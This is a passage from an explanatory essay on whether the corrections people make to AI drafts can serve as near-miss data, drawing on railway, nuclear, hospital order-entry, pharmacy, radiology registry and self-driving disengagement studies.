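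Critics also argue that if small and large accidents had the same causes, their numbers should fall together. *Dismantling the health and safety pyramid*, a University of Waikato blog post, cites figures on US accident insurance claims from one critic, Fred Manuele. Between 1997 and 2003, claims under $2,000 fell by 37%, but those above $50,000 fell by only 7%. Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation* quotes James Howe, a former union safety official, saying that some companies with award-winning injury rates have had some of the worst catastrophes. *Examining the asymptote in safety progress* (Dekker and Pitzer, 2015) describes industries that track minor injuries closely but are still sometimes surprised by large fatal accidents.

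Wright thinks much of this criticism confuses how often accidents happen with why they happen. If a driver tries to beat a train over a level crossing, the outcome depends on the train's speed and how many people are on board, but the cause is the same whether or not anyone dies. That seems right, and it also means Heinrich's ratios never supported his claim about causes. The insurance figures still matter to a manager, though, because they suggest that work on small accidents may do little to prevent large ones.

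The safety researcher Andrew Hale, whom Wright discusses, takes a narrower position that is probably easier to defend. He expects only the near-misses that could have become serious to share causes with serious accidents. At a Dutch chemical plant, he found that almost all the injuries that kept people off work happened while they were doing things like walking around or using the stairs. Preventing falls on the stairs is worthwhile, but it won't prevent a chemical leak. Similarly, a log of AI errors that consists mostly of clumsy sentences wouldn't help anyone prevent wrong doses.

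### A test on the railways

Wright tested the hypothesis with 240 incidents from one UK railway company. Of these, 17 injured or killed someone, 25 caused damage and 198 were near-misses. Many of the near-misses came from CIRAS, a confidential reporting system for railway staff. She classified the causes of every incident using the same list of 21 causes, and an incident could have several. *Near Miss Versus Accident Causation in the UK Rail Industry* (Wright and van der Schaaf, 2005) also describes a comparison at one UK company.

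Only three of the 21 causes varied significantly in their share of the total across severity levels, and all three were more common in the serious incidents.

| Cause | Share of causes, injury or death | Share of causes, near-misses |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures | 16.6% | 6.9% |
| Knowledge-based errors (acting on a wrong understanding of the situation) | 10.2% | 2.3% |
| Training | 7.7% | 0.7% |

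Wright calls this "qualified support" for the hypothesis. A comparison with only 17 injuries or deaths could easily miss real differences. She also set a stricter significance threshold than the usual 5% to allow for the number of comparisons, which reduces the risk of finding false differences but makes it easier to conclude that the causes are the same. At 5%, two of her four broad groups of causes would have differed as well.

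The three differences may partly reflect who investigated. Managers examined the serious incidents and may have been quick to blame training and procedures. Staff reported the near-misses, and Wright suggests they may not have noticed their own knowledge-based errors. She cites earlier work suggesting that other people are more likely to spot such an error than the person who made it. Knowledge-based errors could therefore be as common in near-misses as in serious incidents but missing from the reports. The main worry about AI logs is that they may miss errors in the same way.

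Wright, Dabekaussen and van der Schaaf (2007), in *Predicting the causes of SPAD incidents*, studied trains that had passed red signals on the Dutch railways and found the same pattern of causes in accidents and near-misses. But *The nature and causes of unintended events reported at ten emergency departments* says that researchers still need to test whether the same is true in healthcare.

### People record the errors they notice

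The same emergency-department study cites a comparison of two ways to find things that go wrong in hospital, asking staff to report them and reading patients' records. The two methods found almost no events in common, so anyone who studied only the staff reports would have missed most of the problems in the records. The records turned up more problems with doctors' medical care, while the staff reports the study examined were mainly about nursing.

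An AI override log has a similar bias, because it records an error only if a reviewer notices something wrong. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue that the most serious failures of AI systems are often hard to notice. They describe failures that look like ordinary work, involve several parts of a system at once and build up over time. Some also "degrade correction", meaning they weaken the people and procedures that would have caught the error. For example, users may stop checking an assistant that has been right for months. The paper is a perspective and doesn't estimate how common such failures are.

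The experiments on AI review give some idea of which errors people miss, but not enough to rank them. Physicians using the dermatology assistant were more likely to give up a right answer when they thought a citation supported the wrong one. The child-welfare workers were better at recognising risk scores that were too low than ones that were too high. Reviewers of AI scribes are especially likely to overlook omissions.

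But reviewers can miss even errors that look obvious on the page. Most of the physicians in Biro and colleagues' experiment missed a misspelled drug name. Catching an error probably also depends on what the reviewer knows or can look up. The hotline workers could look up a family's history themselves, but a doctor can't notice that a draft omits a symptom she has forgotten.

Even if people caught a random selection of errors, studying those catches would not fully explain how errors do harm. An AI error does harm only if the AI makes it and every reviewer misses it. When the first reviewer catches an error, investigators can examine why the AI made it, but they have no failed review to examine. A hospital could study a thousand such catches and learn why its AI scribe gets doses wrong, but not why its doctors sign notes with wrong doses. If the doctors sign them because they have 30 seconds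 per note, the hospital could fix that without changing the AI.

### One fault can produce obvious and subtle errors

The best reply is that an investigator doesn't need a representative sample of errors to find a fault, since a single error may be enough to lead her to it.

In Wright's railway example, a train passes a red signal where the track layout keeps other trains out of its way, and the incident is recorded as having no potential for damage or death. The same mistake by the same driver at another signal could kill people. The location affects the outcome, but investigating the harmless incident could still reveal the cause of the deadly one.

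The child-welfare tool shows how this can work with software. Faulty database queries made some scores too high and others too low. If someone had traced one of the suspiciously low scores that workers overrode back to its data, they could have found the failed query, and repairing it would also have corrected the high scores that workers didn't recognise as wrong.

Suppose an AI scribe has two faults. It mishears drug names, usually writing nonsense but sometimes writing the name of another real drug. It also tends to leave out whatever the patient mentions at the end of the visit.

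| Fault | What appears in the draft | Errors made | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mishears drug names | A nonsense word | 180 | 171 | 9 |
| Mishears drug names | Another real drug | 20 | 6 | 14 |
| Omits the end of the visit | Nothing | 100 | 10 | 90 |

Nearly all the errors people caught are nonsense words, which would probably have puzzled the next reader without hurting anyone. But obvious errors are still worth attention, because if they lead the manufacturer to fix the mishearing, the fix also removes 14 wrong drugs that nobody caught.

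Counting the entries in the log would also be a poor way to decide what to fix first. Omissions make up only 5% of the catches but 80% of the errors that doctors missed, so a manager who started with the most common entries would get to omissions last.

This reply depends on someone being able to find the fault, which is often harder with generative AI than with a database query. A language model may invent a citation once and answer the same question correctly the next time. Kasneci and Kasneci's research priorities for the field include better ways to reconstruct what a system did and to diagnose its failures and close calls. Some causes are easier to find, such as a recording that cut out or an old guideline that the system retrieved. In other cases, the organisation may learn only that a certain kind of error keeps happening, which could still help it decide where to add a check.

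Kasneci and Kasneci recommend easy ways to report near-misses, so their argument is not a case against collecting them. They also suggest measuring how many planted errors reviewers catch.

### How close did it come to harm?

Hale's point about stairs and chemical leaks suggests giving more weight to catches that could have ended badly. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has done this with reactor events for decades. It set up its Accident Sequence Precursor Program in the summer of 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004).

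The programme estimates how likely an event was to end in damage to the reactor's core. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains that analysts start with the reports that plants must file and discard about 85% of them in an initial screening. They examine the rest more closely, if necessary with a risk model of the plant. The calculation depends on what happened:

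- If something disrupted the plant, such as a loss of outside power, they calculate the probability of core damage given that event. They take into account any equipment that was broken at the time and the chance that other safeguards would have failed.
- If equipment was broken but nothing disrupted the plant, they calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted.

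An event normally counts as a "precursor" if the result is at least one in a million, and as a "significant precursor" if it is at least one in 1,000. (For disruptions, the NRC uses a higher minimum at some plants.)

How long a fault lasts can matter more than how alarming it sounds. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) describes an operator at the Watts Bar plant who closed the wrong valve, disabling half of a backup cooling system while the other half was out of service for maintenance. The operator reopened the valve four minutes later, and the event did not count as a precursor. At the Catawba plant, a failed part in the ventilation for an emergency generator did count, because the problem had lasted 274 days.

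Weighting events by risk also changes which ones matter most, because a simple count treats them all as equal. Of the 74 precursors the NRC found between 2015 and 2024, two accounted for about 65% of the total risk. The average risk of those two was about 67 times the average risk of the other 72.

### A wrong dose and an invented citation

An organisation could apply the same idea to an AI error by asking how likely the error would have been to get past any remaining checks if the person who caught it had missed it.

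Take the AI-drafted prescription for 50 milligrams instead of 5, which a doctor corrects before she signs. If she had signed it, a pharmacist and then a nurse would have checked it. Suppose the pharmacist misses 20% of such errors and the nurse misses 30%. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that both would have missed it is:

0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06, or 6%

But their mistakes probably aren't independent. The nurse may check less carefully because she knows the pharmacist has already approved the dose, and some wrong doses are harder for everyone to spot. Suppose half the wrong doses are easy to spot and half are hard. The pharmacist misses none of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones, while the nurse misses 10% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones. Their overall miss rates are still 20% and 30%, but now 10% of all wrong doses get past both of them, including 20% of the hard ones.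 With these overall miss rates, at most 20% of all wrong doses could get past both, because the pharmacist stops the other 80%.

Suppose an AI tool invents a case in a legal document. Two lawyers read the draft without noticing. A third, whose review is the last check before filing, looks the case up and can't find it. If she had missed the error too, it would certainly have reached the court.

| | Wrong dose | Invented citation |
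|---|---|---|
| Reviewers who had already missed it | None | Two |
| Checks left after the catch | Two | None |
| Chance of getting through if the catch had failed | 6%, if the checks are independent | 100% |

By this measure, the citation came much closer to getting through, but it wasn't necessarily more dangerous. A tenfold overdose could kill the patient, while the opposing lawyers might spot an invented case or the judge might not rely on it. The invented judgments in the Crown Prosecution Service case reached the court but didn't affect the decision.

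The organisation therefore also needs to estimate how likely the error was to do harm if it got through, and how bad that harm would have been. For example, if half the patients who received the wrong dose would be seriously injured, the 6% becomes a 3% chance of serious injury. The NRC has an easier job because it measures everything against one outcome, core damage. A wrong judgment has no obvious equivalent in overdoses, so a hospital and a law firm would do better to each rank their own errors than to share a single scale.

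The citation is also more informative about what reviewers miss, because two lawyers had already let it through. Catches like this don't fully solve the selection problem, because they still exclude errors that all three lawyers miss. But they probably resemble the errors that do harm more closely than the first reader's catches do. Where only one person checks the AI's work, as often happens with a doctor's note, there may be no later catches to learn from.

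The miss rates have to be measured, for example by planting errors or checking accepted work. Asking people to judge the danger is quicker but may not work well. When CIRAS asked railway staff to rate what could have happened in the incidents they reported, they said a third could have killed someone. Wright suggests they may have exaggerated so that managers would take them seriously, or imagined everything going wrong at once. A separate rating scale for the system's administrators proved unreliable too. It would be safer to log who caught the error, who had already missed it and which checks remained, so that someone can estimate the danger later.

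## Has anyone turned correction logs into near-miss data?

People have turned correction logs into near-miss data, but mostly for human mistakes. US hospitals can find near-misses in their records of cancelled orders, and they have used this method to test safety measures on millions of orders. Amazon's online pharmacy has done something similar with an AI tool by counting the instructions that pharmacists sent back for correction. Radiology departments now pool comparisons between AI results and radiologists' reports, although a disagreement between the two doesn't show which was wrong. California's reports on self-driving cars show the risk of letting companies decide for themselves which catches to count.

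### Orders that a doctor cancels and re-enters

Suppose a doctor orders a drug, notices that she has the wrong patient's record open, cancels the order and enters it again for the right patient. Nobody has been hurt, so she probably won't report it. But the hospital's software has recorded the time and details of every step in its audit log.

The "retract-and-reorder" method searches the log for orders that a clinician cancels soon after placing them and then enters again with one element changed. Spector, Grauer and colleagues (2026) explain in *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* that the first order was probably a mistake, and that the changed element shows what kind. A change of patient suggests that the first order was for the wrong person, and a change of dose suggests that the first dose was wrong.

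A hospital that wants to develop such a measure goes through these steps:

1. Every 30 minutes, a program copies new orders and cancellations from the patient records into a separate database.
2. A query looks for orders that a clinician cancelled and re-entered within set time limits. For wrong-patient orders, the limits are 10 minutes to cancel and another 10 to re-enter. For the newer measures of medication errors, the researchers start with 30 minutes and 10 minutes.
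3. For each match, the program fills in a survey form with the details and emails a link to the research team.
4. A researcher phones the clinician as soon as possible, and no more than six hours after the event. The questions are open ones, such as what happened and what could have prevented it, so the clinician doesn't have to begin by admitting a mistake.
5. Two other clinicians separately read the answers and decide whether the event was the kind of error the query was meant to find. A third settles any disagreement. If a reviewer is unsure, the event counts as a false positive.

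The researchers use the interviews to separate errors from ordinary changes of mind. A doctor may change an order because a new blood result has arrived or the pharmacy has the drug only in another strength. The researchers can adjust the query to leave out these harmless patterns. For example, the wrong-dose query ignores a cancelled order for 40 milligrams if the clinician replaced it with two orders for 20.

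The hospital needs the interviews only while it tests the query. After that, it can search years of old logs without phoning anyone. This is a large advantage over the drug alerts, where researchers had to read patients' records to find out which overrides were appropriate.

### How many near-misses does it find?

Spector and colleagues studied a health system that handled 21.4 million electronic orders in 2018. Clinicians cancelled 385,965 of them (1.8%) within 30 minutes, or more than 1,000 a day.

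| What happened after the cancellation | Orders | Share of cancelled orders |
|---|---|---|
| The same clinician re-entered the order for another patient | 11,537 | 3.0% |
| The same clinician re-entered it for the same patient with a detail changed, such as the dose | 112,114 | 29.0% |
| Anything else | 262,314 | 68.0% |

The last row includes orders for the wrong drug or test, mistaken orders that nobody needed to re-enter (such as duplicates), and cancellations unrelated to any error.

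Drugs made up a quarter of all orders but two thirds of the cancelled ones. Clinicians cancelled 4.7% of drug orders within 30 minutes, compared with 0.8% of other orders.

Most of the wrong-patient events are probably real errors. *Automated search methods for identifying wrong patient order entry* (Garrod, Fox and Rutter, 2023) reports a positive predictive value of 76.2% for the measure. If that figure held for the 2018 data, about 8,800 of the 11,537 orders would have been for the wrong patient. This estimate is rough because the 2018 count allowed 30 minutes for the cancellation instead of 10. There would also be fewer separate mistakes than wrong-patient orders, since a doctor with the wrong record open may place several orders before she notices.

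Spector and colleagues report a preliminary positive predictive value of 86% for orders with the wrong frequency, such as twice a day instead of once. Interviews confirmed 130 of 151 events. The researchers also tested how different time limits would change the result.

| Cancelled within | Re-entered within | Confirmed by interview | Positive predictive value | Events among 6.2 million orders | Sample a trial would need |
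|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2 minutes | 72 of 80 | 90% | 5,643 | 129,720 |
| 15 minutes | 4 minutes | 116 of 134 | 87% | 9,940 | 80,550 |
| 30 minutes | 10 minutes | 130 of 151 | 86% | 13,186 | 61,472 |

The shortest limits give the most accurate list, but the longest ones find more than twice as many events and are only about four percentage points less accurate. With so few interviews, that difference could be due to chance. The longer list is better for testing a safety measure, because the trial can be about half the size. A hospital that planned to investigate each event might prefer the shorter list.

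Spector and colleagues acknowledge that neither list includes errors that reach patients. Like many safety researchers, they assume that near-misses have the same causes as harmful errors. The railway evidence only partly supports this assumption.

The method counts an error only when the same clinician places, cancels and re-enters the order, so it also misses many errors that someone else catches. Garrod and colleagues describe a study in which pharmacists had cancelled nearly half of the medication errors it identified. Spector and colleagues suggest extending the method to cases where, for example, a supervising doctor cancels a junior doctor's order and enters a corrected one.

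Some hospitals use a simpler approach that doesn't have this restriction. Their software lets staff "void" an order, which marks it as a mistake, and choose a reason. In three studies that Garrod and colleagues reviewed, between 70% and 93% of voided drug orders were real errors. As with drug alerts, people were better at indicating that something was wrong than at picking the right reason. In two of the studies, 70% and 80% of the reasons were accurate. In the third, only 48% of the orders voided as "wrong patient" had been entered for the wrong patient.

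### What hospitals have learned from it

When researchers phoned clinicians shortly after wrong-patient orders, they found that interruptions accounted for 80.6% of the errors. Only 10.6% were misclicks on a name next to the intended one in a list. The interviews changed the accepted explanation, because focus groups and surveys in the early days of electronic ordering had suggested that these misclicks were the cause.

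The two causes need different remedies. Larger gaps between the names on a screen would help prevent misclicks but would do little for a doctor who is called away mid-order and comes back to the wrong record. The percentages rely on clinicians' own explanations, though, and clinicians may be more comfortable blaming an interruption than a careless click. The percentages also cover only errors that clinicians caught within minutes. If clinicians are less likely to notice a misclick than a mix-up after an interruption, misclicks could make up a larger share of the errors that reach patients.

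Retract-and-reorder events are also frequent enough to be the outcome measured in a large experiment. In 2016, a US government guide on the safety of electronic records recommended, based on expert opinion, that software show only one patient's record at a time. This seems sensible, since a doctor with four records open has more chances to pick the wrong one.

Researchers randomly assigned 3,356 clinicians to open either one patient record at a time or up to four. The clinicians placed 12.1 million orders. According to Spector and colleagues, the restriction to one record did not reduce wrong-patient orders, so the trial did not support the national recommendation. The trial would have been hard to run with voluntary incident reports, because staff report far too few of these errors.

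The trial compared only the errors that clinicians caught, so its result applies to all wrong-patient orders only if both groups caught about the same share. They probably did, but this isn't certain. For example, a doctor might realise her mistake because she sees the right patient's record open in another window. The group with several records open would then cancel a larger share of its wrong orders, and the restriction would look more effective than it was.

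Other hospitals have used the method to evaluate patient photographs. *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events* (Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues, 2024) examined 3.4 million ordering sessions at a group of children's hospitals in the south-eastern United States. The hospitals had 31.9 retract-and-reorder events per 100,000 sessions before they added photographs to the records, and 24.3 once the scheme was fully running. After adjustment for differences between patients, staff and wards, the odds of an event were 40% lower when the record had a photograph.

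This was not a randomised trial, and only about 17% of sessions involved a patient with a photograph. Patients in cardiac and intensive care, where retract-and-reorder events were most common, were less likely to have a photograph. The researchers adjusted for the type of ward, but the sickest patients may have differed in other ways.

Even before the photographs, the rate at these hospitals was much lower than in other studies, and Rzewnicki and colleagues don't know why. They think a mistake in the data is unlikely because they used search code that others had already validated. The doctors may have made fewer errors or caught fewer of them. Some studies also count individual orders instead of sessions, which gives different rates for the same behaviour. The measure is therefore better for following one hospital over time than for ranking hospitals.

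### Could it find errors in AI drafts?

Spector and colleagues don't apply their method to AI drafts, so the changes suggested here are inferences from how the method works.

As it stands, the query would miss many AI errors because it excludes computer-generated orders and requires the same clinician to enter and correct the order. It would not find an order that an AI system placed under its own name and a doctor replaced. If the AI suggests an order and the doctor signs it, the log may record the order as hers. If she then cancels and re-enters it five minutes later, the query would find the event but count it as an ordinary human error. The first change is to record who or what wrote each order or draft, and to let the query match an AI author with a human corrector.

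A quick edit to a written draft, such as a note from an AI scribe, is much weaker evidence of an error than the quick cancellation of an order. A doctor who cancels an order two minutes after signing it probably didn't mean to place it. But doctors are supposed to edit an AI draft before they sign it, and they may do so within minutes whether they are correcting a dose or improving the grammar.

The query would have to rely more on what changed. Software could extract facts such as drugs, doses, frequencies, diagnoses and the side of the body from both the draft and the signed note, and flag the note only if one of them differs. Here are some invented examples.

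| AI draft | Signed note | Would the query flag it? |
|---|---|---|
| Metformin 500 mg twice daily | Metformin 500 mg once daily | Yes, the frequency changed |
| Pain in the left knee | Pain in the right knee | Yes, the side changed |
| No history of asthma | History of asthma | Yes, the meaning reversed |
| Lexapro 10 mg | Escitalopram 10 mg | No, these are two names for the same drug |
| The patient reports that she is sleeping poorly | Sleeping poorly | No, only the style changed |

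The fourth row needs a list of equivalent drug names, just as the hospital query needed a rule for when two 20-milligram orders replace one 40-milligram order. To find other harmless patterns, researchers would have to ask doctors about the edits. Omissions would need a separate rule, because the doctor adds a fact and the draft contains nothing to compare it with.

A flagged edit still wouldn't prove that the draft was wrong. The doctor may have decided on the lower dose of metformin after the patient left, in which case the draft recorded the conversation accurately. An interviewer could ask the doctor the same afternoon, before the doctor forgot, and check the answer against the recording if the hospital had kept it. The 86% positive predictive value for wrong-frequency orders wouldn't apply to AI drafts, so researchers would have to measure it again for each type of edit, and probably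 again after a major update to the scribe.

The interviews would also answer a different question, which is how doctors notice errors. A doctor can explain why she ordered a drug for the wrong patient, but she usually can't explain why the AI wrote "left" instead of "right". She can only describe how she caught it. Garrod and colleagues found very little research on how clinicians catch their own errors, even in studies where researchers phoned them minutes or hours later. For AI drafts, this would be among the most useful things to ask. For example, if most doctors say they caught a wrong dose because they remembered the patient, the hospital should worry about notes that doctors sign at the end of a long day.

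Somebody also has to act on the results. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "real-time" oversight, such as a radiologist correcting one patient's AI-written report, from "systemic" oversight, in which people look at many outputs together and retrain or redesign the system. Corrections usually serve only real-time oversight, but a query like this would also pass them on to the people responsible for systemic oversight.

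### Near-misses at Amazon Pharmacy

Amazon's online pharmacy has used near-misses to evaluate an AI tool in daily use. Doctors often write prescription instructions in shorthand. A pharmacy technician turns them into plain directions for the patient, and a pharmacist then checks the result. If the technician types "once daily" instead of "once weekly" for methotrexate, a drug for arthritis and some cancers, the overdose could kill the patient.

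*Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* (Pais, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes MEDIC, an AI system that suggests medication directions to pharmacy technicians. It uses a small language model to pick out the dose, frequency and other components of the doctor's instructions, then assembles them according to pharmacy rules. It makes no suggestion if it finds an inconsistency, such as instructions to "apply" a tablet. MEDIC also warns technicians when the directions they type seem to differ from what the doctor wrote.

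The researchers defined a near-miss as an error that somebody catches and corrects before it reaches the patient. They counted the directions that pharmacists judged to be wrong and returned to the technicians. Returning wrong directions was already part of the pharmacists' job, so the study created no extra paperwork for them. Unlike an edit to a doctor's note, each return also came with a second person's judgment that the text was wrong and a record of that judgment.

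Amazon replaced its existing suggestion software with MEDIC for a trial period and compared the results with those from a period using the existing software. Near-misses involving directions fell by 33% (95% confidence interval 26% to 40%). The share of suggestions that technicians accepted rose by 28.5% in relative terms, and they edited the accepted ones 44.3% less often.

The simplest explanation is that MEDIC's suggestions were better, so technicians passed fewer errors on to the pharmacists. But as Pais and colleagues acknowledge, this was a before-and-after study, so other things may have changed in the meantime. The count also omits errors that pharmacists missed. If their detection rate had fallen from 90% to 60%, they would have sent back a third fewer directions even if just as many were wrong. A fall that large seems unlikely, but a smaller one could explain part of the result.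 Amazon could have checked for this by having a second pharmacist review a random sample of the approved directions from both periods.

The near-miss count also reflects the combined performance of the technician and the AI. When a technician spots a bad suggestion and types the right directions, the pharmacist sees nothing wrong and the count doesn't change. Nor does it change when MEDIC warns a technician about a mistake and she corrects it while typing. Pais and colleagues found these corrections hard to track, so they tested the warnings on 795 past errors that pharmacists had caught. MEDIC flagged 95.1% of them, but Pais and colleagues report that it performed differently in live use, which they attribute partly to unpredictable human behaviour and poor data.

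Before the trial, reviewers checked several AI systems' suggestions for 1,200 past prescriptions. The paper also calls the errors they found near-misses, although they could have become near-misses only if a technician had used the suggestions. Claude 2.1, a general-purpose model from 2023, made 4.38 times as many of these errors as MEDIC. A model that the researchers trained on 1.5 million of the pharmacy's own examples made 1.51 times as many as MEDIC.

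That second comparison shows how the number of near-misses depends on what an AI attempts. MEDIC gave no suggestion for roughly a fifth of the prescriptions, while the other model always answered. On the prescriptions where MEDIC did make a suggestion, the other model made about 42% fewer errors than MEDIC. MEDIC did better overall because it stayed out of the hard cases. That may well be the safer design, but a log that counted only errors would miss the reason for it, so the log should also record when the AI declines to answer. (Amazon's earlier software wasn't part of this test, so the results can't confirm that MEDIC was better than the system it replaced.)

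Most of the researchers worked for Amazon. They gave these comparisons as ratios because the underlying error rates are confidential, and they reported the trial's results only as percentage changes. Readers therefore can't tell whether 33% fewer near-misses means a few fewer each day or thousands fewer.

During the trial, Amazon also set up a queue of cases for quality specialists to review. A prescription entered the queue if a technician:

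- declined MEDIC's suggestion;
- accepted it but edited it heavily;
- accepted it, and a pharmacist later sent the directions back.

Each entry included MEDIC's output at every stage, so the specialists could find out whether it had misread the doctor's instructions or used wrong information about the drug. They then corrected the drug database or the training examples, and the company retrained the model. This is the closest of these cases to a near-miss system for AI, because experts use ordinary corrections to find and fix the causes of errors. Its main weakness is that it would miss a wrong suggestion that both the technician and the pharmacist accept, because nothing would send that suggestion to the queue.

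### Comparing AI with radiologists' reports

Amazon's data come from a single company. The American College of Radiology (2024), the main professional body for US radiologists, launched a registry called Assess-AI in November 2024 to pool data from many hospitals and clinics. It monitors AI tools that look for particular findings in medical images. The American College of Radiology (2026) lists 12 uses for these tools, including detecting bleeding in the brain, blood clots in the lungs and spinal fractures, and estimating a child's bone age.

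As the American College of Radiology's *Assess-AI FAQs* explain, each participating site submits four kinds of data:

- the AI tool's result;
- the text of the radiologist's report;
- details of the scan, such as the equipment;
- the patient's demographic details, such as age and sex.

The sites remove identifying patient information except the scan date. A language model then reads each report and answers a simple question, such as whether the radiologist found bleeding in the brain. The registry compares this answer with the AI tool's result and calculates how often the two agree, called the concordance rate.

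Radiologists don't have to fill in anything, because they write the reports anyway. Without a registry, monitoring can be patchy. Ten participants in an interview study, *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, were not monitoring their AI tools, largely because many of their projects were still at an early stage. Most answers therefore described how participants first evaluated an AI tool. A fairly common method was to manually compare the tool's past results with radiologists' reports.

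However, a disagreement in the registry isn't necessarily a near-miss. Either the AI or the radiologist may have been wrong. The language model may also have misread the report, which is why the College calls the model's answers "surrogate ground truth". Even if the AI was wrong, the registry's four kinds of data don't include what the radiologist thought before she saw its result. She may have rejected its advice or written her report without looking at it.

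Agreement is just as hard to interpret. If an AI tool misses a small bleed and the radiologist misses it too, the case counts as concordant, although it is an escaped error. A radiologist who always copied the AI's result without checking it would have a concordance rate of 100%.

The rate also depends on how common the finding is. Suppose 5% of head scans show bleeding and the radiologists' reports are always right. A useless AI tool that always answered "no bleeding" would agree with 95% of the reports. The registry's dashboards also show how often each finding occurs, which should help a hospital notice when a finding's rarity is affecting the rate.

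Each site can compare its concordance rate with the national rate for the same tool and use. It can't see any other organisation's figures, according to the American College of Radiology's *Assess-AI Report User Guide* (2025). If disagreements increase, staff can match the anonymous cases to their own records and investigate.

Coombs, Cook and Nierengarten (2026), in *ARCH‑AI + Assess‑AI*, describe an application for this purpose. It shows a reviewer the scan, the report and the AI result side by side, so that she can work out why they disagree, and she can send her conclusion back to the registry. They suggest that a hospital might discover in this way that an AI tool had become less reliable after a software update to its scanners. (Two of these three authors work for the College.)

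This local review could turn disagreements into near-miss data. If reviewers recorded whether the AI or the radiologist was right in each case, whether the radiologist had seen the AI result first, and what harm the error could have caused the patient, the registry could count intercepted AI errors across the country. Reviewers would also need to check some of the cases where the AI and the report agreed.

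Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tested a system in which radiology staff accept or reject an AI's findings. They tested it at two British National Health Service organisations, using old chest X-rays and two commercial AI tools. Four readers at each site judged 18 X-rays in each of ten sessions over three months. When they rejected the AI's findings, they had to pick one of three reasons: the input data were incorrect, the results were incorrect, or the result was of poor quality.

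Agreement with the AI stayed level at one site but rose at the other. The readers at the second site had probably changed, because neither company updated its software during the study and the researchers had chosen the X-rays at random. Luis and colleagues suggest that these readers were starting to trust the AI too much. In ordinary use, rising agreement could also mean that the AI had improved.

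That is plausible, but the readers may also have learned what the AI was good at, or become more used to the rule that they could accept a result only if they agreed with every finding in it. The comparison didn't involve checking who was right, so it can't distinguish these explanations. It was also a simulation with eight readers, and some of the researchers work for the company that makes the monitoring platform. The design is still useful, because a hospital could give its staff the same kind of fixed test once or twice a year, include some cases with known answers, and see whether the staff were becoming less critical.

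### Why takeover counts were hard to compare

California tried to collect similar data about self-driving cars. Under rules that took effect in 2014, companies that tested these cars on public roads had to send the state's Department of Motor Vehicles an annual report on "disengagements". A disengagement occurred when a car left autonomous mode because its technology failed or the test driver had to take control immediately for safety. Companies also reported how many miles the cars had driven in autonomous mode, and where and why each disengagement happened.

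The department published the reports, and journalists often used them to rank companies by how far their cars drove between disengagements. But the figures weren't comparable, because each company decided for itself when safety had required the driver to take over. Google replayed takeovers in a simulator to work out whether the car would have hit anything. Partway through 2018, Apple switched from counting almost every takeover to counting only the ones it considered important.

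The cars also drove on different roads. A driver has fewer reasons to intervene on a quiet suburban street than in the centre of San Francisco, so a company could improve its figures by choosing easier routes. It could also tell its drivers to wait longer before taking over, which would be dangerous. The reports covered only testing, so they left out journeys that a company made under a permit for commercial service.

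The hospital method avoids some of these problems because the query applies one rule to every order, and neither the doctor nor the hospital decides which events to include. A similar method for cars might count every takeover, whatever the reason, and have an outside reviewer judge a random sample. In 2025 the department proposed replacing the disengagement reports with reports on system failures that affect how the car drives, which would count faults more than catches.

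## Why do the people who catch an error not record it?

Most people who catch an error fix it and carry on without recording it. Research in hospitals, pharmacies, a chemical plant and the space industry suggests four reasons. People feel the matter is closed once they've fixed the problem, they see a good outcome as a success, they see little point in reporting a mistake they corrected themselves, and many are short of time or afraid of blame. None of this research involved AI. Recording is probably even less likely with AI drafts, because correcting them is already the reviewer's job, though people may find it easier to report software than a colleague.

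The number of missing reports could be very large. The ECRI and ISMP Patient Safety Organization, which collects reports from healthcare providers, has received more than 5 million. According to ECRI's *What is Near-Miss Reporting?*, two thirds described events that reached the patient, and only 15% were labeled "near miss". Even if near-misses were no more common than events that reached patients, staff would have reported them less than a quarter as often. ECRI believes they are 10 to 100 times as common, which would make each one roughly 45 to 450 times less likely to be reported than an event that reached a patient. That range is very uncertain because estimates of how common near-misses are vary widely.

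### Fixing the problem ends the matter

For *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures*, Tucker and Edmondson (2003) watched 26 nurses at nine hospitals for a total of 239 hours. They chose most of the hospitals for their reputation for excellent nursing. They saw 194 failures, of which 28 were errors, meaning that someone did a task wrongly or unnecessarily. The other 166 were "problems", such as missing supplies, broken equipment or incorrect information, which stopped a nurse from working as planned.

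In 93% of the problems, the nurse did only what she needed to do to keep caring for the patient. One nurse ran out of clean linen on a night shift, so she took some from another unit. Her patients got clean beds, but the other unit had less linen, and nobody responsible for supplying linen learned that her unit had run out.

Tucker and Edmondson counted any action that drew attention to the problem towards the remaining 7%, even if the nurse only told the department that had caused it. One nurse phoned the manager of an intensive care unit to explain that a new colleague had left a specialised bed on the wrong ward, and began by saying that she didn't want to get anyone in trouble.

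The nurses worked hard, and many stayed after their shifts, without pay, to finish caring for their patients. But most of those interviewed thought their manager expected them to deal with daily disruptions on their own, and they worried that asking for help would make them look incompetent. They also felt good when they solved a problem alone. Yet they lost an average of 33 minutes per eight-hour shift to failures that the hospital could have prevented, which left them even less time to deal with the causes.

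For a doctor, a faulty AI draft is much like the problems the nurses faced, such as missing linen, because it is incorrect information that comes from somewhere else and holds up her work. If an AI scribe keeps mishearing the name of a drug, 50 doctors might each correct it once a week without anyone telling the manufacturer. The doctors may be even less likely than the nurses to pass the problem on, because they may not know who maintains the scribe, whereas a nurse knows where the linen comes from.

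### A good outcome looks like a success

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), students, NASA employees and NASA contractors rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near-miss or a failure. They rated the manager about the same after a near-miss as after a success, and significantly differently only after a failure.

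In further experiments, Dillon and Tinsley gave participants data about the chance of failure, and some also read about earlier near-misses. Those who knew about the near-misses made riskier choices themselves. The results indicate that they felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. Their choices could have been sensible if they had taken the near-misses as evidence that failure was less likely than the data suggested.

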